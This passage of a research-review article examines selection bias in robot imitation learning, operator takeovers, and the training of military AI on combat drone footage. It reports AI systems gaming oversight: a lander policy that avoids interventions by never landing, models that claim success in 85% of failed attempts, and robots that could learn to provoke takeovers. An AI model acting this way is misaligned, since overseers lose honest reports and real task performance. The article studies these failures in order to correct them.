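| Plus 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| Plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Plus 50 robot recoveries and 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| Plus 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, with the EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

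The human videos helped little without robot recoveries, because a gripper can't execute a hand's movements as commands. EgoRecovery therefore uses the videos for only two things. One part of the network learns how large the remaining correction is and how it unfolds over time, while the robot's own data supply the direction and the grip. Another part, a gate, estimates whether the scene calls for a recovery. When the researchers forced the gate to stay open, success from normal starts fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, so a policy trained on many recoveries can evidently start correcting when nothing is wrong.

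Using human recoveries instead of human successes accounted for only about 6 points of the rise from 52.5% to 85.0%. It raised the rate from 65.0% to 71.2%, a difference of five attempts in 80, and the new method added the last 14 points. The failed scenes were also of the same kinds as those in the training data, so the results don't show that a robot could recover from an unfamiliar failure.

Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains across a wider range of tasks. Four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failed scenes. The researchers mixed these recoveries with LIBERO's original demonstrations and excluded them from the test.

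| Policy | Failed scenes: before | Failed scenes: after | Normal starts: before | Normal starts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

The paper's text gives 20.8% as OpenVLA-OFT's starting rate on failed scenes, but its results for the four task sets average 23.0%, so the improvement is about half as large as stated.

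The retraining made a single pass over only about half of the mixed dataset, which may explain part of the weak result. OpenVLA-OFT also had little room to improve from normal starts. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason, that a policy also has to detect its own mistake in the middle of a run. A test that starts from a failed scene measures what the policy does after a mistake, but not whether it would have detected one. Corrections that operators make while a policy is running address this problem more directly.

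### The case for filtering

A dataset can include recoveries and still leave out some bad recordings, because a clone also copies hesitant movements and needless detours. Hejna and colleagues point out that the developers of OpenVLA gave much less weight to DROID, a collection of 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions, because it made their policy worse.

Their own filter scores each demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information between states S and actions A:

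I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is high when the demonstrations contain varied actions, and H(A | S) is low when the state makes the action predictable. In demonstrations that are good in this sense, actions differ between situations but are consistent within each one.

On a simulated task of moving a can between bins, a policy trained on the higher-scoring demonstrations did over 10% better than one trained on all 300. Hejna and colleagues also recorded demonstrations on a real arm, and in half of them the operator deliberately made a mistake, such as dropping an object or taking a long detour. Discarding the lower-scoring half improved the policy for loading a dish rack. For putting a pen in a cup, training on everything worked slightly better, though each policy had only 15 trials. The researchers think learning the harder pen task from images required more data, even poor data. The discarded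 recordings may also have contained useful recoveries, since an operator who drops the pen has to pick it up again to finish the task.

A score of this kind is likely to penalise recoveries. Suppose the gripper closes in 100 recordings, and the operator then lifts it in 95 of them but reopens it in 5 because it is empty. If the network can't distinguish an empty gripper from a full one, the next action becomes less predictable, and H(A | S) at that moment rises from 0 to 0.29 bits. The five recoveries would tend to score worst, although only they show what to do after a miss.

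A recording that includes both a mistake and its repair teaches a clone to miss as well as to try again. A curator can avoid this by separating the two. In RoboFailAtlas and EgoRecovery, the recoveries begin after the mistake, so the policy has no mistake to copy. Existing recordings could be used the same way if someone marked when the failure began and when the recovery started, as Ye and colleagues recommend for future datasets. Training could then skip the actions that caused the failure.

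Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. On two LEAF tasks where failure was hard to see, the AI models controlling the arm reported success in 85% of their failed attempts. Filtering by those reports would have kept most of the failures and labelled them as successes.

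## Takeovers: what an operator's decision to step in reveals

Most of the recovery demonstrations in the last section began from failures that researchers had set up or selected. An operator can also supervise a running policy and take control whenever she thinks it needs help. If the system records the whole run, the log contains her takeovers and, unlike the cup films, every moment when she left the robot alone.

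Moments when the operator doesn't step in are harder to interpret. The operator may approve of what the robot is doing, may not be paying attention, or may be waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

### Labelling the moments around a takeover

HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to take over, trains only on the parts of a run that she controls. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the rest as well. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the operator leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. The robot learns a cost for every action in every situation, subject to three rules:

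- its own actions well before a takeover cost less than a threshold;
- its last actions before a takeover cost more than the threshold;
- the operator's action costs less than any alternative in the same situation.

The researchers tested EIL on a model car that had to make a sharp right turn without hitting anything. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car plans 15 steps ahead.

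| Method | Operator's steps before collisions stopped | All steps | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Behaviour cloning | never stopped (1,680) | never stopped (1,680) | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | | | 0.0114 |

The car trained with HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner, but it weaved. It had learned mainly from the swerves the operator made to rescue it, and hardly at all from the smooth driving that needed no rescue. This is the same selection bias as in the cup films, with takeovers in place of handovers.

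*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gave takeovers extra weight in cloning, on the grounds that people tend to step in at the hardest points of a task. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also singled out the moments just before a takeover. Their system, Sirius, raises takeovers to half of the training data, gives the steps before them no weight at all, and keeps the share of the original demonstrations unchanged. For an invented log of 1,000 steps, this gives:

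| Type of step | Steps in the log | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 100 | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 750 | 40% | 0.53 |

Sirius reported gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods. Performance fell when the researchers removed the special treatment of any one group. They also chose a 15-step window, but for a different reason from Spencer and colleagues. The Sirius operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. Each task had only one operator, so the window and the gains might not carry over to other people.

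### A model of the decision to step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replaced the fixed window with a model of how the operator decides. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in situation s. The model works as follows:

1. The operator has an action in mind. She favours better actions, and the probability that she would choose a, written π(a | s), is proportional to exp Q(s, a).
2. She can't see the robot's next action, so she predicts it from experience. Averaging Q over her predictions gives the value she expects from the robot, V.
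3. She takes over with probability Φ(Q(s, a) − V − c), where c is the effort of taking over and Φ is the area under the standard normal curve, as in Heckman's correction.
4. Averaging over the actions she might have in mind gives the overall chance of a takeover:

P(takeover | s) = Σ π(a | s) × Φ(Q(s, a) − V − c), summed over the actions a.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose moving slowly, as the operator would, is worth 3, while rushing is worth −1 if the jar is glass and 2 if it is plastic.

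| Jar | What she expects the robot to do | V | c | Chance that she takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Rush half the time | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Plastic | Rush half the time | 2.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Glass | Always move slowly | 3 | 1 | 16% |
| Glass | Rush half the time | 1 | 3 | 16% |

Step 1 implies that Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s), so the model can use the policy's probabilities in place of Q, and nobody has to write down the values. One network learns the policy and another learns what the operator expects the robot to do. Both are trained to predict when she takes over and, during takeovers, what she does, so the moments without a takeover also shape the policy.

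MILE came first or tied for first on four simulated tasks. On a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole, it reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while HG-DAgger, Sirius and similar methods improved little. In a study with ten people, it predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network and better than always guessing that the person would not step in.

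The simulated operators took over according to MILE's own model, so the simulated results favour MILE whether or not real operators behave that way. The real-robot and human results don't have this problem, but they cover a single task. The researchers also set c, which represents the difficulty of taking over, by hand, so fitting the model can't reveal that a particular operator finds it unusually difficult.

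### Does silence mean approval?

In the last two rows of the jar table, the operator does nothing 84% of the time, even when the robot is about to rush at a glass jar. In one row she trusts the robot too much, and in the other the controls are too much trouble to use. If training treated her inaction as approval, the robot would learn to rush.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) accept that actions the operator leaves alone are compatible with what she wants, but their robots don't copy those actions. Their method assigns a high value to her actions and a low value to the ones she overrode, then uses the whole log to estimate which earlier actions lead towards either kind. It trained a legged robot and a wheeled one within 15 minutes. The method reduces the harm from mistaking inaction for approval, but it doesn't identify why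 the operator did nothing.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people take over from a robot. Eight people each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers trained a separate reference policy to estimate the value of each situation and action. By this measure, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. Its recent progress differed much more, and people tended to take over after that progress had stalled or reversed. A robot could therefore take a poor action without prompting a takeover if it had been making good progress.

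The researchers used these findings to predict takeovers in data they had held back.

| Prediction based on | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress predicts takeovers better, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted never happened. The comparison also leaves out MILE's rule, which depends on both what the operator expects and the quality of the action. According to the paper's appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the study partly measured how well they followed instructions.

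*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that people's decisions to step in depend on what the robot has been doing as well as its current state. Participants often waited until the end of the task to do so.

Takeovers are also imperfect evidence of what the robot should have done. In the eight-person study, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The reference policy may have undervalued approaches it had rarely tried, such as grasping an object from the other side. Even so, these figures are a reason not to follow Sirius in weighting every takeover heavily.

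Teegavarapu and colleagues instead treat takeovers as suggestions to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, but prevents the bonus from raising the value of earlier situations. Otherwise the robot could learn to make the mistakes that prompt takeovers. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a similar method without the bonus never succeeded.

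### Experts wait longer

What it means when an operator doesn't step in also depends on who the operator is. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could step in once per recording by giving the robot a new destination. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself, and the robot explored more after their help than after a novice's, which was not significantly better than no help.

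In one recording, the robot never got badly stuck, but it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected it, and the rest did nothing because they had missed the mistake. Asking operators how sure they are wouldn't identify the reliable operators, since novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experts at 6.8.

The limit of one takeover may have encouraged experienced people to save it. Only five of the 27 people were experts. The statistical tests also appear to treat each person's four responses as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the differences between groups.

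### Avoiding takeovers without doing the job

Even if operators let a robot continue only when they approved of what it was doing, the robot could avoid takeovers without completing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. A policy trained with *RLIF* (2023), a method that penalises takeovers and uses no other measure of success, learned to stay away from the ground.

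Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible descriptions form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest takeovers make up one face of it. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from what she would do, that face is a single point, her own policy. If she intervenes only to prevent one specific disaster, the face is large and includes many useless policies.

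Their algorithm, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), chooses among these policies by staying close to the one the robot started with, π₀. It maximises

−(expected takeovers) − ω × (distance from π₀)

where ω sets how much the starting policy matters. Suppose the lander makes a single choice, and π₀ crashes 60% of the time, lands 30% and hovers 10%. With a very small ω, RIFT removes the crashes and keeps the other two in proportion, so it lands 75% of the time and hovers 25%. RLIF has no reason to prefer either and would split them evenly. But if π₀ had landed 10% of the time and hovered 30%, RIFT would land only 25% of the time.

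RIFT is guaranteed not to increase takeovers compared with π₀, but it may not do the task better. In simulation it usually outperformed RLIF, especially when takeovers carried little information and the starting policy was good. When the researchers built a starting policy that encoded nothing about the task except how to avoid takeovers, RIFT barely changed its success rate. All the supervisors in these tests were programs.

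### Which options did the operator have?

A takeover can also help a learner infer the operator's goal. The usual approach is to ask which goal would make her choices likely. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, pointed out that the answer depends on what else she could have done. If a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, a robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes paying more. They call this mistake about the available options choice-set misspecification.

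The standard formula is

P(choice | goal, options) = exp(β × value of the choice) / Σ exp(β × value of each option)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Let β be 1, and suppose a teleoperator can either hand over a cup quickly or decline, because the robot's slow mode is broken. A quick handover is worth 2 to her and declining is worth 0. She would have preferred a slow handover, worth 3. She hands the cup over quickly.

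The learner initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities: she prefers slow handovers, or she prefers quick ones and values a slow one at only 1.

| Options the learner assumes | Chance of "quick" if she prefers slow | Chance of "quick" if she prefers quick | Learner's belief that she prefers quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick or decline (correct) | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Quick or slow | 27% | 73% | 73% |
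| Quick, slow or decline | 26% | 67% | 72% |

When the learner has the operator's options right, her choice provides no evidence about speed. A learner that replaces "decline" with "slow" infers the opposite of the truth, and after five such handovers it assigns 99% probability to that wrong conclusion.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grid worlds. The learner did worst when its list of options left out some real ones and included unavailable ones, among them the one the person would have liked best. It then lost an average of 2.06 points of reward, compared with 0.23 when it only added unavailable options. When it only left out real options, it tended to be overconfident but lost just 0.04 on average, provided that the best option was still available to the person and on the learner's list. The researchers suggest erring towards a long list of options, but this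 helps little in the table above, where restoring "decline" lowers the mistaken belief by only one point because "slow" is still on the list.

A learner that takes into account that the operator could decline can still misjudge her preferences if the records leave out the times she did. In the original cup example, she handed over the cup on 100 of 1,000 occasions. With β = 1, the formula implies that a handover was worth ln(100/900) = −2.2 to her compared with doing nothing. The films show only the 100 handovers. If the learner adds one imaginary decline to keep the estimate finite, it gets ln(100/1) = +4.6 and wrongly infers that she strongly preferred to hand over the cup, when she was mildly reluctant.

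### What the log has to contain

A takeover log can correct this error only if it runs continuously, including while the robot works alone. Preferably, it also records which controls were working, so that the training data show what options the operator had. Even then, the log omits any job for which the operator never started the robot.

An operator's silence suggests that the robot is acting well only if she is watching. Suppose the robot acts wrongly in 100 of 1,000 moments, and an attentive operator takes over in 80 of those and in 36 of the other 900. The robot is then wrong in 20 of the 884 moments she leaves alone, or 2.3%. If she watches only half the time, the figure rises to 6.4%. If she never watches, it is 10%, the same as the robot's overall error rate, so her silence carries no information. Engineers could estimate how much she misses by planting faults at known times in simulated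 runs. Her standards also need to be steady. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) does not use this kind of imitation learning for car drivers because it works well only when takeovers are consistent.

Finally, training must account for how long the operator takes to react. Suppose it discards the 15 steps before each takeover and labels earlier steps acceptable. If the robot goes wrong 40 steps before a patient expert takes over, 25 bad steps are labeled acceptable. If a nervous novice takes over after only 5 bad steps, 10 good ones are discarded. RIFT handled a fixed delay in simulation, but a real operator's delay probably varies with the mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this by assuming that the operator takes over once the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. With a threshold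 of 10, an error of 1 per step would bring her in after about ten steps, while a single error of 12 would bring her in at once. Planting faults of different sizes would show whether a given operator behaves this way and what her threshold is.

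## Combat drone footage used to train AI

Ukraine, Russia and an American company now offer combat drone footage to developers who train AI. When a drone crew films someone and flies on, the video doesn't show whether the crew recognised a civilian, had no weapon or never noticed the person. It is just as hard to tell why a supervisor leaves a robot alone, but a model that misinterprets a drone crew's behaviour could contribute to someone's death.

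### Who holds the footage and who may use it

OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, began in 2022 as a live display that showed commanders video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. Its team later realised the video could serve as a record of the war and started to store it. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, reported that the archive had reached 2 million hours of video.

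Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has a separate collection called Avengers, which comes mostly from DELTA, the army's battle-management system. In March 2026 the government agreed to let foreign partners train models on its battlefield data (*Ukraine is the first country in the world*). The first Ukrainian firms signed licences for the training platform, Avengers Labs, in August (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). In September, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose projects. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, and developers can't download them.

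Another Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, mainly holds images of enemy drones, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The American company is Enabled Intelligence, which labels data for the US government. In an interview with the news site DefenseScoop, its chief executive would not say where the company's Ukrainian footage came from (*Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, 2026). The information here about the Russian platform comes from Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a short report by a state outlet.

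| Collection | Contents | Who may train on it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCHI | 2 million hours of video from over 15,000 crews (December 2024) | Not announced; some allies had shown interest | Hunder |
| Avengers Labs | 5 million annotated frames | Approved Ukrainian and foreign companies | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Ordinary and thermal images, mainly of aerial targets | Over 100 Ukrainian companies | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
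| Enabled Intelligence | Over 500,000 hours, with labels for aerial objects, vehicles and ground activity | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries | DefenseScoop |
| Russian defence ministry | Processed video of drones in combat | Over 40 organisations | Sputnik |

Drone flights can also produce full demonstrations, which pair what the operator saw with what she did, as behaviour cloning requires. According to MIT Technology Review's *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace* (2026), each flight records the operator's control inputs as well as images and video, and no authority yet regulates the trade in these data. However, the ministry describes Avengers Labs as a set of annotated frames and doesn't mention giving developers the control inputs.

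### Recognising, following and deciding

Developers could use this footage to train a model to recognise objects, to follow a target marked by an operator, or to copy the operator's decision to engage. Only the first two uses are well documented in public.

The ministry reports that a recognition system trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry also describes drones that continue towards a target after an operator selects it. Hunder reported in 2024 that thousands of drones could already complete a flight this way.

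In another, more autonomous scenario from the ministry, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry doesn't explain this phrase, which could refer to rules that people wrote in advance. In other accounts, the operator has a larger role. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify the target. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the AI recommends an engagement and the operator decides.

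None of this shows that anybody has cloned operators' decisions to engage. The closest is a proposal by OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, who told Hunder that AI could learn combat tactics from the archive. Ukraine's system for recommending engagements could also have learned from past ones, but Myronenko doesn't say how it learned. Militaries keep much of this work secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

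Selection affects the three uses differently. A model that follows a marked target learns to predict where the target will be in the next frame, so it matters little that its training videos all show attacks. But if a person surrenders after the operator has marked them, nothing the model has learned would make it stop, so a human must still be watching and able to call off the attack.

A recognition model can be trained without the operator's decisions, but it needs examples of every kind of person it may encounter. The ministry lists infantry among the targets in its data and mentions no label for civilians, though the list may be incomplete. If civilians appear in the frames without a label, training treats them as background and the model learns to ignore them. This prevents false alarms, but the model then can't warn an operator that civilians are nearby. If the frames contain no civilians,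 the model trains only on soldiers and may label any person as one.

The ministry also reports that its system detects 70% of enemy targets. That figure measures what the system misses, not how often it flags the wrong person. Suppose a detector finds 70% of enemy soldiers and wrongly flags 5% of civilians:

| Place | Soldiers | Civilians | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are civilians |
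|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly deserted front line | 1,000 | 100 | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Inhabited town | 1,000 | 9,000 | 700 | 450 | 39% |

The same model is far more dangerous in the town, although its 70% detection rate hasn't changed. The mix of people changes again when the data are used outside the war. In August 2026, the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* announced a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data to help protect British bases from protesters and spies. The project uses buried cables rather than drone cameras, but any threat model it took from the battlefield would have the same problem.

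### Does the footage show only attacks?

A dataset that contains only strike videos has the same gap as the cup films, and a clone trained on it would learn to attack everyone. A strike video can also fail to show the outcome. The Kyiv Independent described a crew whose video cut out on impact, so they checked the view from a reconnaissance drone. It showed no explosion, and one of the crew concluded that the weapon was a dud. Anyone labelling the strike video alone could easily have recorded a successful hit.

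Publicity clips go through a further selection because someone chooses which strikes to show. They may leave out failures, ambiguous cases and anything embarrassing to the side that publishes them.

The large archives almost certainly include many people whom nobody attacked. OCHI stored live feeds regardless of what the crews did next. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that Ukrainian drones film large areas of terrain as well as Russian forces, and Kertai (2026), in *Automating Drones*, describes the Enabled Intelligence collection as continuous aerial video. The Russian ministry's archive may be an exception. The ministry describes it as video of drones' "combat use", which sounds closer to a collection of strikes, but Sputnik gives too little detail to be sure.

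Preparing the data for training can narrow it further. At 25 frames per second, 5 million consecutive frames would amount to only 56 hours of video, so annotators must have chosen a tiny part of what Ukraine's drones filmed. Myronenko says the ministry prioritizes data with direct operational relevance. Footage of a street where nothing happened may not qualify, although it could be a good example of when to leave people alone.

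Even a complete archive may not contain the reason for leaving someone alone. Suppose drones film 1,000 people:

| What happened | People | Did the crew decide whether to attack this person? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew attacked | 100 | Yes |
| The crew judged the person to be a civilian | 170 | Yes |
| The crew saw that the person was surrendering or wounded | 10 | Yes |
| The crew didn't notice the person | 300 | No |
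| The drone had no weapon | 320 | No |
| The crew was busy with another task | 100 | No |

The engagement rate was 100% in the strike files and 10% in the whole archive. Among the 280 people about whom a crew made a decision, it was 36%. Crews deliberately spared only 180 of the 900 people they did not engage. Many of the other 720 may be soldiers, so labelling all 900 as decisions not to engage would blur the difference between soldiers and civilians that the model should learn.

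The unarmed drones raise the problem Freedman and colleagues described, in which a learner is wrong about the options a person had. A reconnaissance crew that doesn't attack may have had no way to do so, so the lack of an attack isn't evidence about the people it filmed.

### When running away looks hostile

Strike footage can also teach a model to mistake evasion for hostile intent. UNITED24 Media describes videos in which a soldier jumps or a driver swerves to avoid a drone. Civilians would do the same, but if annotators label everyone under attack as an enemy, everyone who evades a drone in the training data will be labeled an enemy.

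The swerve is like the dashboard light, which came on because the driver had braked. It happens after the decision to attack, so it can't have been a reason for that decision. If a model treats it as a reason, its drone could approach a civilian's car and make the driver swerve, and the model would then rate the driver as more likely to be an enemy. Footage of civilians reacting to drones that didn't attack them would help to weaken the association between swerving and being attacked. Ending each strike video when the person notices the drone would also help, though it would remove any attempt to surrender.

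### A civilian recorded as an enemy

In August 2026, Russian military channels celebrated a clip of what they called the "elimination" of enemy forces near Kramatorsk, in eastern Ukraine. Independent monitors realised that it showed a drone attacking an unarmed young civilian on a bicycle. In *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds*, a Scripps News report, Bellini (2026) traced the flight, including the 15 seconds when the pilot could see the cyclist. By the time Moscow tried to remove the clip from Telegram, it had spread around the world.

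No public evidence shows that the clip entered a training set. But if a developer had used the caption as a label, it would have trained a recognition model to classify a cyclist as an enemy soldier. A held-out test would not reveal the mistake if its labels came from the same captions. Suppose 1,000 strike videos all carry the label "enemy" and 20 of them show civilians. A model that labels everyone an enemy would score 100%, while one that classified every video correctly would score 98%.

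Correcting the caption would repair the recognition data but not a dataset for cloning, because the recorded action is still an attack. A clone would copy it whether the pilot mistook the cyclist for a soldier or knew that he was a civilian, so the file doesn't belong among examples of good decisions. The words "struck anyway" in Bellini's headline suggest that the pilot knew, but a video alone can't establish his intent.

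One clip doesn't show how common such errors are. The monitors could check this one because military channels had published it. Human Rights Watch likewise used a video that a Russian military-affiliated channel had posted in October 2024, in which a drone approaches a man's car. Strike footage that stays on a military server gets no such scrutiny unless the military arranges it.

### Why intent matters in law

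International humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that the law also protects combatants who are wounded or sick or have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Civilians become lawful targets if they take a direct part in hostilities. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the person is protected.

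A soldier's status can therefore change within seconds, with no change of uniform. The model would have to infer what the person intends or can do, often from small cues. SIPRI gives raised arms as an example of an indirect sign, or proxy, that developers might use to detect surrender. But someone with an injured arm may be unable to raise it, and a motionless person may be wounded or hiding.

Careful crews make signs of surrender especially rare in strike footage. Suppose 20 soldiers try to surrender, and the crews notice 19 of them and hold their fire. The strike footage then shows only one person with raised arms, and the crew attacks that person. An agent trained to imitate the crews from this footage would always attack people who surrender, although the crews spared 95% of them. Crews that obey the law more closely leave fewer examples of surrender in the footage, and every remaining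 example shows the wrong action.

*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog that summarises SIPRI's findings, describes two ways that bias can harm civilians. A system may mistake them for a threat. For example, if it learned to associate groups of armed men with the enemy, it may misidentify a hunting party. It may also fail to detect civilians, for example wheelchair users if its training data include none. The second error matters even when the intended target is lawful, because the law also prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and attackers cannot weigh harm to civilians they have not detected.

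Bias can also grow during a war. SIPRI notes that more people may have disabilities and civilians may move around differently, so older data no longer reflect local conditions. A system that keeps learning from feedback may also become biased toward a particular user's preferences.

SIPRI's conclusions come from published research, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. These conclusions identify plausible risks but don't show how often existing systems make these errors. Outsiders can't easily find out because there is no transparency about military datasets or the assumptions behind them, as ICRC's *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024) points out.

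### Recording the decision not to attack

The most direct correction is to log declined engagements and the reasons for them. Part of the logging system already exists, since the ministry reports that DELTA records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets every day. Each entry for a declined engagement could give a reason from a short list, such as "civilian", "surrendering", "wounded", "unsure" and "unable to act". It should also record whether the drone was armed, which would distinguish operators who chose not to strike from those who couldn't.

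Crews can't explain their decision about every person they pass, especially under fire. They could log each attack they considered and rejected, and reviewers could examine a random 1% of the remaining footage. Each case in that sample would count as 100, the same kind of weighting as for the cup films. This would supply the denominator data that police stop files lack.

Reviewers would still need to check the stated reasons. A crew that worries about an investigation may choose whichever reason looks best, and "civilian" could become the default answer for anyone it didn't attack. Reviewers can catch some of these errors by watching the video, but not those that depend on something the crew heard over the radio. They also can't reliably add reasons to the millions of hours of footage already in storage. They can label the people in it, but they would have to guess why a crew left them alone.

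### Independent labels and tests

Reviewing labels is easier, because it can start with existing footage. In *Battlefield Data for AI*, Herranz recommends that each label include how certain it is, who made the observation, how it was verified and whether it is disputed. He also wants the original files preserved, because preparing video for training often means cropping it and removing details that investigators might need as evidence of a crime. Herranz runs a company that sells training data, so he has a commercial interest in the standards he proposes, but these suggestions make sense regardless.

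Nobody could recheck 5 million frames by hand, but a random sample would be enough to estimate the error rate. If reviewers checked 2,000 randomly chosen labels from separate videos and found 2% of them wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 1.4% and 2.6%. The reviewers should come from outside the unit involved and should not know whether it attacked, because knowing could influence their judgement of who the person was. They would need security clearance, which limits how independent they can be.

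Testing models on protected persons is also feasible. Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) describes a United Nations research project that planned to recommend checking military datasets and algorithms for different outcomes by gender, age, race and ability. These checks should also cover people who are surrendering or wounded. Avengers Labs is well placed to run such a test because developers must train their models inside the ministry's platform. The ministry could give every model the same test before releasing it, without showing developers the test footage.

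The test would have to be large. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. Frames from the same video don't count as independent cases, since a model that gets one right will probably get the others right.

Real footage of surrender is scarce, so some of the cases would have to come from actors. Staged scenes can show people in many postures, with different injuries or in wheelchairs, without putting anyone at risk. But if every surrender takes place on the same training ground, a model may learn to recognise the training ground rather than the surrender. Actors should therefore also play soldiers who aren't surrendering, in the same places and clothes. As in the paired tests of software agents, the model should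 pass only if it gets both scenes right.

Bruun and Bo warn that collecting more information about a local population to make data more representative can mean more surveillance and less privacy. Footage gathered to help a model recognise civilians could also help someone track them.

### Limits that don't need the missing footage

It is uncertain whether anyone will require these measures. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine promises safeguards on data, intellectual property and export controls, and includes plans for joint work on AI assurance. It doesn't mention civilians or humanitarian law, but it is a short, non-binding statement, and more detailed arrangements are due to follow. An expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said Ukraine had no regulation limiting military uses of AI. Humanitarian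 law still applies, and Bruun and Bo argue it may already oblige states to reduce bias.

They also propose restricting where autonomous weapons operate. If users can't check a system's choices once it is active, they should use it only where those choices don't depend on judging people's behaviour or characteristics, for example against clearly identifiable military objects in places without civilians. Brave1 Dataroom's main purpose nearly meets this condition, since an approaching attack drone has nobody on board who could surrender. For systems that might attack people, the restriction is more dependable than any correction to the data, because it doesn't require a model to learn from decisions that nobody recorded.
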